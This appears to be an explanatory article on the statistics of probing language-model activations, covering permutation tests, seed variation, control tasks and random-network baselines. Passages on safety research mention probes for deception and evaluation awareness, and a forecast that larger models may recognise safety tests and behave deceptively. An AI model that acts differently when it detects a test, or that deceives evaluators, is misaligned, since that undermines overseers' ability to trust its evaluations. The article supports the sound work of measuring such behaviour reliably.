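# Reliability of small-sample probing studies: permutation tests, variation between seeds, and trends across model sizes

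## Probing studies and their sources of random variation

In a probing study, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they carry some piece of information, such as the tense of a sentence or whether a statement is true. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the wider field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the method's heyday to 2016–2019, when researchers found many properties that a classifier could read out of a language model. Safety researchers have since used it to look for deception, sycophancy and the ability to tell a test from real use.

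Every probing result comes from a sample of sentences and one or a few trained networks, and different choices would have given different numbers. How much this matters depends on what the researchers claim.

### From activations to a probe

A language model processes text in layers, each of which transforms the output of the previous one. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers, called activations, for each word or word fragment. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) studies multilingual BERT, in which this list has 768 entries. Training, rather than a designer, determines what each entry represents. A probe is a rough way to find out what information the list contains. If a simple rule can predict a label from the list, the list contains information about that label.

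*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) is a simple example of a probing study. Marks and Tegmark wrote true and false statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", ran them through Meta's Llama 2 models and recorded the activations at the end of each sentence. They trained a probe on a random 80 percent of the items, where an item is a statement with its label. When testing on the same set of statements, they scored the probe on the held-out 20 percent.

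Without held-out items, the score would not show whether the activations carry information about the labels. A linear probe has one adjustable weight per activation, and with 768 weights it can generally separate 700 training items perfectly, even if their labels are random.

Researchers build most linear probes in one of two ways. Logistic regression turns the activation vector h into a probability, P(true | h) = σ(w·h + b), where w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training chooses w and b to maximize the probability of the training labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. The difference of class means, which many papers call a mass-mean probe, requires no optimization. It subtracts the mean activation of the false items, μ⁻, from that of the true items, μ⁺, to get the probe's direction, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. An item's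 score is θ·h.

Suppose a network had only two activations. Two true training statements have the values (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two false ones have (1, 2) and (1, 4). The class means are (4, 2) and (1, 3), so θ = (3, −1), and a new statement's score is three times its first activation minus its second. The point halfway between the means scores 5, so we subtract 5 from every score to put the boundary at zero. A held-out statement at (3, 2) then scores 9 − 2 − 5 = 2, so the probe classifies it as true.

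Logistic regression and the difference of means can classify about equally well and still give different directions. Marks and Tegmark explain that if a second feature also varies among the items, and its direction is not at right angles to that of truth, logistic regression adjusts its weights to cancel the interference, while the difference of means does not. The gap between the directions can be large. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how models rank competing instructions, found that both probes separated the classes cleanly in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, but the average cosine between their directions was 0.069 in absolute value, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular.

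### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of held-out items that the probe classifies correctly. It depends on a threshold, the score above which the probe labels an item positive. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe scores a random positive item above a random negative one, so it requires no threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

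Suppose the toy probe gives three held-out true statements the scores 4, 2 and −1, and two false ones 1 and −3. With the threshold at zero, it classifies three of the five correctly, an accuracy of 0.6. Lowering the threshold to −2 raises the accuracy to 0.8, although the probe is the same. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a true and a false statement, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83, regardless of the threshold. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses AUROC because no single threshold is comparable between logistic regression and the difference of means, or between familiar and unfamiliar data.

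### Decodable information and used information

A high score shows that a simple rule can decode the label from the activations, but not that the model uses that information. Belinkov (2021) treats this gap as one of the main limitations of probing in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method. Researchers train the probe after the model, and the probe's score does not involve the model's own output. Belinkov cites an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where a property was the same for every example and therefore could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models' activations.

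Intervening on a model's activations gives more direct evidence of whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities, then shifted the activations of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 along each probe's direction while the model judged Spanish–English translations. On their scale, 0 means that the shift changed nothing and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The difference-of-means direction reached 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction 0.13, though the two probes classified the translation statements with very similar accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov, who studied single neurons and grammatical attributes, likewise found that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not the same. So "carries" is best read narrowly, to mean that the information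 is accessible to a linear rule, which is the sense Manek (2026) adopts for probe results in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*.

### What could have come out differently

The most obvious source of random variation is the choice of test items. In the toy example, leaving out the true statement that scored −1 raises the AUROC from 0.83 to 1. Real test sets are larger, but some are still small. Bajwa and Poesio tested their deception probes on sets of 54 and 742 examples. If a probe's true accuracy were 0.8 and the examples were independent, the measured accuracy would typically be off by about five percentage points on the small set and one and a half on the large one. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, found that common probing datasets range from hundreds of items to more than 100,000.

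Even with a fixed set of items, a probe's results can vary with which items are randomly chosen to train it and which to test it. One remedy is to repeat the random split many times. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports 100 runs for each set-up, each using a new random subset of sentences to train the probe.

The probe may also depend on its starting point. The starting point hardly matters for the difference of means, which is a fixed formula, or for logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights, which has a single best solution. More elaborate probes can reach different solutions from different starts. Bajwa and Poesio trained one such probe, which learns how much weight to give each word, from three random starts and averaged the scores. The probe seed is the number that sets the probe's random start or the split of the items. Changing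 it doesn't alter the model and takes little compute.

The training seed is the random number that fixes a model's initial weights and the order of its training data, and changing it means training the model again. Hardly anyone outside the developer can afford to do that for a large language model, so most probing studies use the one network that the developer released.

Results can also depend on which model sizes researchers are able to study. Developers release models in families of a few sizes, trained with broadly the same recipe, and researchers use the released sizes that fit on their hardware. Manek's probe scores for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, for example, rise over the three smallest sizes and drop at the fourth, so a study that stopped at the third would have reported only a rise.

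### Null hypotheses, p-values, intervals and power

Researchers use null hypotheses and p-values to assess whether chance could explain a result. Suppose a probe classifies 20 held-out statements, ten true and ten false, and gets 15 right. The null hypothesis is the precise statement of "no effect" against which researchers test the result. Here, it is that the probe is guessing, with an even chance of being right on each statement. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the calculation, were correct. A guesser would get 15 or more right about 2.1 percent of the time, so p = 0.021.

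The 2.1 percent figure was calculated by assuming that the probe is guessing, so it can't be the probability that the probe is guessing. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this misreading first among 25 common ones. Training seems to do little to prevent such mistakes. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings in every group, from students to people with substantial statistical education.

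A small p-value doesn't mean the effect is large either. A probe that is right on 1,060 of 2,000 statements has a p-value of about 0.004, lower than before, but its accuracy is only 53 percent. A large p-value doesn't show that there is no effect, because a small study may have been unable to detect one. Greenland and colleagues also stress that the p-value tests all the assumptions together, including the assumption that nobody picked the analysis for its result. A researcher who tries forty layers and reports the best layer's p-value as if it were the only one violates that assumption.

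A confidence interval is often more useful. It is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of many valid studies, usually 95 percent. For 15 correct out of 20, the interval runs from about 51 to 91 percent accuracy. For 1,060 correct out of 2,000, it runs from about 51 to 55 percent. The small study's result is consistent with both an excellent probe and a nearly useless one, while the large study's result is strong evidence that its probe is poor.

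Power is the probability, before anyone collects the data, that a test will reject the null hypothesis if an effect of a given size is real. With 20 statements and a cut-off of p = 0.05, a probe must get at least 15 right to pass. A probe whose true accuracy is 70 percent would do so in only 42 percent of studies. Zhu and colleagues look for a power of at least 80 percent, a common convention. Greenland and colleagues calculate that even with 80 percent power each, two studies of the same real effect will land on opposite sides of the cut-off about one time in three, so such a pair of results is not a contradiction.

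All of these quantities refer to an imagined repetition of the study. In the example, the repetition uses 20 newly drawn statements and the same network. What should vary between repetitions depends on the study's claim.

### Three claims of rising strength

The claim "this model's activations carry X" is about one fixed set of weights, so the training seed cannot undermine it. The choice of items, their split and the probe seed can, but enough items will usually settle the claim for the kind of text they represent. For example, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.999 for Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, with a 95 percent interval from 0.998 to 1.0, which leaves little doubt for that model on that dataset. The interval comes from a bootstrap, which redraws items from the existing data, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the score, here 10,000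 times.

"Models trained this way carry X" is a claim about a training recipe, and the same interval is almost no use for judging it, because all 10,000 redraws used the same network. One released model gives a sample of only one from that recipe. If the developer had trained the model again with a new training seed, the score might have been much the same or noticeably lower, and adding test items cannot show which.

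The claim that "X becomes more decodable as models grow more capable" is subject to all of these sources of random variation at every model size, and also depends on which sizes and families are tested. Marks and Tegmark present evidence that linear representations of truth "emerge with scale". They used thousands of statements but compared only three sizes of Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that results from a single family may not hold for others. Such studies usually vary the parameter count, so a claim about capability also assumes that larger models are more capable.

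This last claim nevertheless matters most for AI safety because it extends to models that nobody has built. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, fitted a curve to probe scores from 15 models and concluded that it "enables forecasting deceptive behavior in future larger models". A developer who believed this forecast would have reason to redesign its safety tests before training its next model. If the developer wrongly dismissed the forecast, it might keep relying on tests that the next model could recognise. The forecast depends on the trend being real and continuing beyond the largest model measured. It also depends on larger models acting on what a probe can decode, which a probe score cannot establish for a model of any size.

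## Permutation tests for a single probe

The p-value for 15 correct answers out of 20 relied on the assumption that each guess has an even chance of being correct, independently of the others. This assumption often fails for trained probes, because the classes may be unequal, the researcher may have tried several settings, or the score may be an average over overlapping splits of the same items. A permutation test doesn't require this assumption. The researcher shuffles the labels to break any link with the activations, then repeats the same procedure to see how well it scores.

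1. Run the complete procedure on the real labels, including any choice of settings, the fitting of the probe and the test on held-out items. Record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels over the items and leave the activations as they are.
3. Run the complete procedure again on the shuffled labels and record the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The resulting scores form the null distribution, the range of scores that this procedure reaches when there is nothing to find.
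5. Count the labellings that score at least as high as the real one, including the real one itself. Their share of all the labellings tried is the p-value.

The language model has to run only once, because shuffling the labels doesn't change its activations. Each shuffle requires one more round of probe fitting, which takes little time for a linear probe.

Ronald Fisher described the idea behind permutation tests in 1935. In 2003 Golland and Fischl applied it to classifiers that sort medical scans into two groups, a task for which training examples are scarce. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes label shuffling as a test of whether a classifier has found a real class structure in the data.

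### Eight items and seventy labellings

Suppose a researcher predicts that a particular activation is higher for true statements than for false ones, and measures it on eight statements. Its values are 9, 7, 6 and 4 on the four true statements and 5, 3, 2 and 1 on the four false ones. The true statement has the higher value in 15 of the 16 true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94.

There are 8!/(4!·4!) = 70 ways to label four of the eight items true, few enough to check them all. Labelling the four highest values true gives an AUROC of 1. The real labelling gives 15/16, and the other 68 give less. So two of the 70 labellings score at least as high as the real one, and p = 2/70, or 0.029.

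If the real labels had separated the values perfectly, p would have been 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest p-value possible with these eight items. The next possible p-values are widely spaced. An AUROC of 14/16 gives p = 4/70, or 0.057, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The figure of 1/70 applies because the researcher predicted the direction. If the probe instead learns the direction from the labels, swapping all the true and false labels reverses the refitted probe but leaves its accuracy unchanged. With equal classes, the labellings therefore come in pairs with equal scores, and the lowest attainable p-value is 2/70. Phipson and Smyth (2010) likewise show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that two groups of equal size halve the number of distinct values of any statistic that ignores direction. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026), which retrains a classifier for every labelling,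 gives the minimum p-value as 1/M for M distinct labellings. This holds only if no other labelling ties with the best one.

The limit falls quickly as the number of items grows. Ten items in two equal classes have 252 labellings, and 20 items have 184,756. The limit becomes a serious problem again only when a researcher shuffles something scarcer than items, such as model sizes.

### Exchangeability

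Observations are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when we reorder them. If truth has no connection with the activation in the example, the labels are exchangeable over the eight items. Given the eight measured values, each of the 70 labellings was then equally likely to be the real one, so the real labelling had a 2 in 70 chance of ranking in the top two. Statisticians call the test exact because the p-value comes from counting and doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation.

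The argument doesn't depend on how the activations are distributed, how many there are or how good the probe is. A probe that overfits the real labels also overfits the shuffled ones. *The Classification Permutation Test* (2016) even allows accuracy on the training items as the score, since it defines the score to include both training the classifier and measuring its accuracy.

The false positive rate can be lower than the cut-off. With eight items and a cut-off of 0.05, only the p-values 1/70 and 2/70 pass, so the test rejects a true null hypothesis 2.9 percent of the time. Ties can also lower the rate, and they are common when accuracy is measured on a small test set, because 20 test items allow only 21 different scores. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2018) describes a correction that breaks ties at random. The correction makes the false positive rate equal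 the cut-off, but two researchers with the same data may then reach different conclusions.

Exchangeability can fail when examples are closely related. Ten paraphrases of one sentence share a label and have nearly the same activations, so a researcher has to keep their labels together when shuffling. The choice of shuffle also determines what a rejection means. An unrestricted shuffle breaks every link between labels and activations, so a low p-value is evidence of some link, which may be sentence length rather than truth. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) tested whether image models group written words by meaning. In one check, they shuffled category labels only among words of similar length, so word length alone could not explain a score above the shuffled ones. They also compared their models with an untrained network, which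 is a different kind of null.

### Random shuffles and the formula (b + 1)/(B + 1)

A hundred items in two equal classes have about 10²⁹ labellings, so researchers draw a random sample of shuffles instead. If B is the number of shuffles and b is the number that score at least as high as the real labels, then

p = (b + 1)/(B + 1).

The added ones count the real labelling. If the null hypothesis is true, the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores, so the chance that b or fewer shuffles match or beat it is (b + 1)/(B + 1). If two of 99 shuffles match or beat the real score, p = 3/100.

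Many researchers and software packages use b/B instead. Phipson and Smyth accept that b/B is an unbiased estimate of the p-value that infinitely many shuffles would give, and explain why it is still wrong. An estimate is sometimes too low, and a test that treats it as the p-value rejects true null hypotheses too often. Under the null hypothesis, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to B, so

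P(b/B ≤ α) = (⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1),

where α is the cut-off and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 20 shuffles and a cut-off of 0.05, this is 2/21. The researcher who believes that the false positive rate is 5 percent actually has a rate of 9.5 percent. With 200 shuffles the rate is 11/201, or 5.5 percent, which hardly matters for a single test.

It matters a great deal when many tests are run, because b/B can be zero. A full enumeration can never give zero, since it always counts the real labelling, and a sample of the labellings can't provide stronger evidence than the full set. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes, each tested with 1,000 shuffles. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have an estimated p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them. Testing 768 activations in each of 12 layers in the same way would produce about nine such zeros from noise.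 The uncorrected version still appears in published tools. For example, *MVPANI*, a toolkit for analysing brain scans, defines the p-value as the share of shuffled accuracies that equal or exceed the real one.

The corrected formula gives slightly too large a p-value when there are few possible labellings, because random shuffles then repeat one another. With ten items, a statistic with a predicted direction, and 100 random shuffles that all do worse than the real labels, the formula gives 0.0099, whereas Phipson and Smyth calculate the exact value as 0.0080. The gap disappears as the number of possible labellings grows.

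Hemerik and Goeman regard Phipson and Smyth's proof as incomplete, because it treats shuffles of one dataset as if they were fresh datasets drawn under the null hypothesis. They supply the missing conditions, the first of which is that the count must include the real labelling. Second, the random shuffles must be drawn uniformly, either with replacement from all possible shuffles or without replacement from all except the one that changes nothing. Third, the set of possible shuffles must form a group, meaning that it includes the shuffle that changes nothing, it includes the reverse of every shuffle in it, and applying any two of its shuffles in succession gives a shuffle that is also in the set.

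The last condition rules out a method that some researchers have used. In a "balanced" permutation, each new class takes half its members from each old class. With eight items, 36 of the 70 labellings qualify. These permutations do not form a group, because two in succession can restore the real labelling, which is not balanced. Using only balanced permutations makes the null distribution seem cleaner, since no trace of the real classes remains, but it gives too many false positives. It leaves out the labellings that most resemble the real one, and those are the most likely to score high when the real labelling scores high by luck.

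### The limit set by the number of shuffles

With 200 random shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/201, or 0.00498, however strong the effect. For *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, Zhao (2025) wrote 636 sentences that express states of mind from collapse to serenity, gave each one a numerical score and one of seven ordered labels, and trained probes on activations or embeddings from five models. All ten p-values were 0.00498, which Zhao correctly reports as the minimum attainable. Because they are all at this limit, the equal p-values are no evidence that the effects are equally strong. The probes explained between 63 and 79 percent of the variation in the numerical score.

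A permutation test needs enough shuffles for a p-value to reach the cut-off. The common Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, so ten tests at 0.05 require p-values of 0.005 or less. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, just below 0.005. If an eleventh test were added, no probe could pass. A researcher who plans 40 tests needs at least 799 shuffles. More shuffles make finer p-values possible, but they add no information about the network, because every shuffle reuses the same items.

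### Shuffling after tuning

For each shuffle, the researcher must repeat every choice that was made using the real labels. Otherwise the score on the real labels is the best of several attempts, while each score on shuffled labels comes from only one.

Small samples make this advantage large. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) took brain scans of a person who was looking at faces or places and reversed the labels in every other session, so that the expected accuracy was 50 percent. He then ran almost 50 standard combinations of classifier and settings. With all 12 sessions, the accuracies ranged from 44 to 52 percent. With four sessions, the highest was 71 percent. If a researcher picked that combination and ran a permutation test on it alone, the result could look highly significant.

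Zhao's study has a mild form of this problem. For one of the five models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Zhao chose layer 24 after a preliminary comparison of layers that used the labels, then kept that layer for every shuffle instead of repeating the comparison. The real scores were so far above the shuffled ones that this choice is unlikely to explain them, though it could have with fewer sentences or a weaker effect.

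The remedy is to repeat the tuning for every shuffle. *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea*, a brain-imaging study, tried ten settings for how many features to keep. For each of 10,000 shuffles, the researchers ran all ten settings and kept the highest accuracy. They compared the real accuracies with the distribution of these maxima, so the shuffled data had the same ten attempts as the real data.

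### Shuffling only some of the labels

A test that needs less compute keeps the fitted probe and shuffles only the labels used to score it. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes this test, which checks whether that particular classifier differs from chance, from retraining after each shuffle, which checks whether any classifier that differs from chance can be learned. The first test may be the right one for a monitor that a developer has already built and will not retrain. A claim about what the activations carry needs the second.

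Shuffling the labels without refitting the probe can be badly misleading if the probe was fitted on any of the items used to score it. For example, a probe with 768 weights can fit 700 random labels perfectly. If we keep that probe and shuffle the labels, its accuracy drops to about 50 percent every time, so p reaches its minimum even though the original labels were random. If we refit the probe after each shuffle, its accuracy is 100 percent every time, so p = 1.

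MVPANI and the sleep apnea study instead shuffle the training labels and keep the real test labels. This is sound for a single split, because the training labels are exchangeable with one another under the null hypothesis. But cross-validation divides the items into folds and tests each fold with a classifier trained on the others, so every item is used for training several times. The sleep apnea study reshuffled the training labels at each step, so one item could have different labels in different steps. No real labelling can produce this, so the argument that the test is exact no longer applies. Shuffling all the labels once, before dividing the items into folds, avoids the problem.

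### Fifty percent as the baseline

Many studies skip the shuffles and compare accuracy with 50 percent. But if 14 of 20 items are true, a probe that always answers "true" is right 70 percent of the time. Chance accuracy can differ from 50 percent even when the classes are equal in size. Suppose a researcher has four true and four false items, and tests on each item after training on the other seven. A useless probe that always predicts the more common training label will score zero, because leaving out an item puts its own class in the minority. The shuffled fits are subject to the same effects, so their scores show the accuracy to expect by chance from that procedure.

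Even where 50 percent is the right average, accuracies measured on small test sets vary widely around it. Varoquaux calculates that for 100 independent items and a true accuracy of 75 percent, 90 percent of measured accuracies fall within about seven percentage points of the true value. On real brain scans the margin was at least ten points, because the observations were correlated and training the classifier added more variation. The median sample size in the 642 neuroimaging studies he compiled was 89. Researchers can also underestimate the margin of error if they calculate it from the spread between folds, because the folds share training data. In his simulations, the usual formula gave margins at most 0.7 times the correct width.

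In neuroimaging, published studies with smaller samples tend to report higher accuracies, a pattern that noise and selective reporting would produce. Varoquaux acknowledges that large samples may also be more varied and therefore harder to classify. He considers permutation tests a good safeguard, but his literature search suggested that only about 15 percent of studies that decode brain scans used them.

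### T-tests between repeated fits

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* uses shuffled labels differently. For each combination of model, training sentences and test sentences, Li and Kim matched their 100 runs, usually on 1,600 sentences each, with null probes. They fitted the null probes in the same way but with shuffled training labels. They then compared the two sets of accuracies with Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two means, and used the Holm–Bonferroni method to correct for the number of combinations.

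The difficulty is the number of repeats. For R repeats on each side, the test statistic is

t = (difference between the means)/√(s₁²/R + s₂²/R),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets. For a fixed difference, t grows with the square root of R, and the researcher chooses R. Suppose that the real fits average 51 percent and the shuffled ones 50, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points in both sets. With 20 repeats, p is about 0.2. With 100 it is about 0.005, and with 1,000 it is below 10⁻¹⁷. The sentences and the language model are the same in all three cases. The extra fits only measure more precisely how these particular sentences behave, including any accidental association between their labels and the activations. Correcting for the number of combinations does nothing about this.

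In addition to the t-test, Li and Kim required the mean accuracy to be at least 5 percent above the null. They based this margin on a control, the word just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where there is nothing to detect. Probe accuracy on the control ranged from 2.62 percent below the null to 1.65 percent above it. The margin makes their positive results credible. On 2,000 independent test sentences, an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so chance would rarely produce a gap of five. The margin protects less against chance in their smallest foreign-language datasets, which have 280 sentences and a standard error of up to 3 points. The reported "probe success" is thus best understood as a result about the size of the gap. Its p-value depends partly on R, which was 100 in most experiments and 20 in one.

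Zhao's procedure repeats the split without this problem. Zhao averaged the scores from 20 random splits, then reran all 20 splits for every shuffle and averaged again. More splits would make each average steadier but could not bring the p-value below 1/201.

### Items and power

A study needs about 40 test items to have an 80 percent chance of showing that a probe with a true accuracy of 70 percent does better than 50-50 guessing. It needs far more to distinguish between two good probes.

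Zhu and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares two probes on the same test items. The test uses only the items that exactly one probe gets right, because the others don't show which probe is better. The statistic is (n₁ − n₂)²/(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ is the number of items that only the first probe gets right and n₂ is the number that only the second gets right. Under the null hypothesis, each of these items is equally likely to favour either probe.

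They compared probes for verb tense on BERT, a language model, and on GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. The accuracies differed by about three points in their largest sample. A test set of 1,024 items was too small to detect this difference with 80 percent power, but 4,096 items were enough. They also damaged BERT by training it briefly on scrambled text, which made probes for swapped words 9 to 15 points worse, and 256 test items were enough to detect that drop. When they compared a simple and a more complex probe on the same BERT activations, the accuracies were about one point apart, and even 16,384 items were not enough to establish a difference.

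A rough calculation gives similar numbers. If two probes disagree on 30 percent of items and their accuracies differ by 13 points, a study needs about 140 test items for 80 percent power. If the accuracies differ by only three points, it needs about 2,600. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of items needed.

Probes on adjacent sizes in a model family often differ in accuracy by only a few points. If two probes disagree on 30 percent of 300 test items, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 3.2 points, so a true rise of three points could easily show up as a fall.

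## What a probe should be compared with: shuffled labels, control tasks and untrained networks

A low p-value against shuffled labels is evidence of a link between labels and activations, but it isn't evidence that the network created the link. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict whether a word is a noun. "Table" is nearly always a noun, so if the probe can identify a word from its activations, it can learn a list of nouns. It would then easily beat probes trained on shuffled labels, perhaps even on an untrained network.

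Ruling out these explanations requires other null hypotheses. One is that the probe merely memorises a label for each word. Another is that any network with the same architecture would support an equally good probe, whatever its weights. A score can be highly significant against one null hypothesis but not significant against another.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. Their real task was to assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word in English sentences. For the control task, they drew a random part of speech for each distinct word and used it for every occurrence of that word. "Love" might be labelled an adverb every time, whether it was a noun or a verb in the sentence.

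An ordinary shuffle gives each occurrence of "love" its own random label, so no probe can predict the held-out labels, and accuracy stays near chance however flexible the probe is. In a control task, every occurrence has the same random label, which a probe can learn from the training sentences and predict in the test sentences. Its accuracy then shows how well it can recognise words and memorise an arbitrary label for each. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

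They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model whose two main layers represent each word in its context. On the first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The flexible probe's extra 0.1 points on the real task may therefore come from memorisation. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points.

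High selectivity shows that the real labels are easier to learn from these activations than arbitrary labels for the same words. But it isn't a p-value, and it also depends on how hard the control task is. In a second experiment, Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which other word each word depends on grammatically. The control task gave each word one of only three rules: attach it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control task, so its selectivity was negative, but this doesn't show that the activations lack grammatical information.

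Hewitt and Liang argue that only the probe can learn a control task, because the labels are random. Their own results complicate this argument. They trained the same kind of linear part-of-speech probe on both ELMo layers and on an untrained network that used ELMo's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before context is added. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives each probe's accuracy on the control task.

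| Activations | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The control score varies by more than ten points with the same type of probe, so it must depend partly on how easily the probe can identify words from the activations. Hewitt and Liang use this variation to interpret the second layer, where the probe scores only 0.3 points higher on the real task than it does with the untrained network. Because word identity is harder to read from that layer, they conclude that the probe must rely on other properties that emerged in training. This is plausible, though the control score doesn't show what those properties are.

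*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a sharper conflict between two tests of selectivity. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48 percent on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another experiment in the paper suggested it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that a network's representations can't encode random labels. If the probe alone produced the control score, it should be able to learn the control task from any representations.

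Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline in 2026 and interpret a high value as a sign that the activations encode the property. But the untrained network in the table has a selectivity of 20.6, so a high value can't show that training produced the information.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to weakening probes at all. They measure what the activations R reveal about a label T by their mutual information,

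I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy, a measure of its prediction error, can't be lower. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. A researcher who restricts the probe to make it more selective gets a worse estimate.

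Pimentel and colleagues instead compare the activations with a representation of the same word without its context. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate than this control in only five of eleven languages. For types of grammatical dependency, it gave a higher estimate in every language they analysed, but by at most 12 percent. Their argument against simple probes applies to claims about the total information in the activations. If saying that activations "carry" a property means that a linear rule can extract it, the claim has to be tested with a linear probe.

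A control task also needs a feature that recurs across items. In many safety datasets every item is a different prompt, so giving each prompt a random label would be the same as an ordinary shuffle. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position instead of word identity. Its probes predict whether a set of activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers patch it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting their position.

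The paper uses two controls for what a probe can learn from position alone. The "origin control" gives all activations from the same position one random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by recognising position. The "within-position control" shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. All 50 probes at the layers in the main text had a higher AUROC than their within-position controls. The average gap was 0.284 for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.263 for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The control probes reused the penalty chosen for the real labels, which slightly favours the real probes, but that advantage is unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

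### The dead salmon and the random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ran a similar test on a BERT model with random weights. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. They looked for correlations between the main directions of variation in each layer and whether the review was positive or negative. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, but they deliberately did not correct for multiple tests and don't expect these correlations to survive a correction. A probe trained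 on the same activations also did better than guessing.

The analogy fits the correlations better than it fits the probe. A dead brain can't respond to photographs, so every apparent effect in the salmon was noise. But the random BERT received the words of each review, and although its weights scramble them, different sentences still produce different activations. A probe can learn that the pattern produced by "awful" tends to go with negative reviews, and this can work on new sentences.

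Other interpretability methods also give similar results on trained and random networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that are rarely active. Across a wide range of sizes of Pythia models, common measures of feature quality were often similar for trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised networks.

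### Three experiments with randomised networks

Méloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a significance test. They keep the sentences and labels, draw new random weights for the network, and repeat the probing. They calculate the p-value as for shuffled labels, but count random networks instead of shuffles. The first version of the paper used 20 random networks in each of three experiments.

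The first experiment used linear probes for sentiment on every layer of the standard BERT model, with 1,000 film-review sentences and ten-fold cross-validation. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the random networks. The gap between trained and random networks still grew in the later layers.

The part-of-speech experiment used 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, and only these layers did significantly better than the random networks. The effects were also much smaller against random networks than against a baseline that always guesses the most common label.

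In the third experiment, they predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model's activations for the place names. Here they randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, so the null hypothesis was that Pythia's trained layers add nothing to its trained embeddings. Failing to reject it wouldn't have shown that training was irrelevant.

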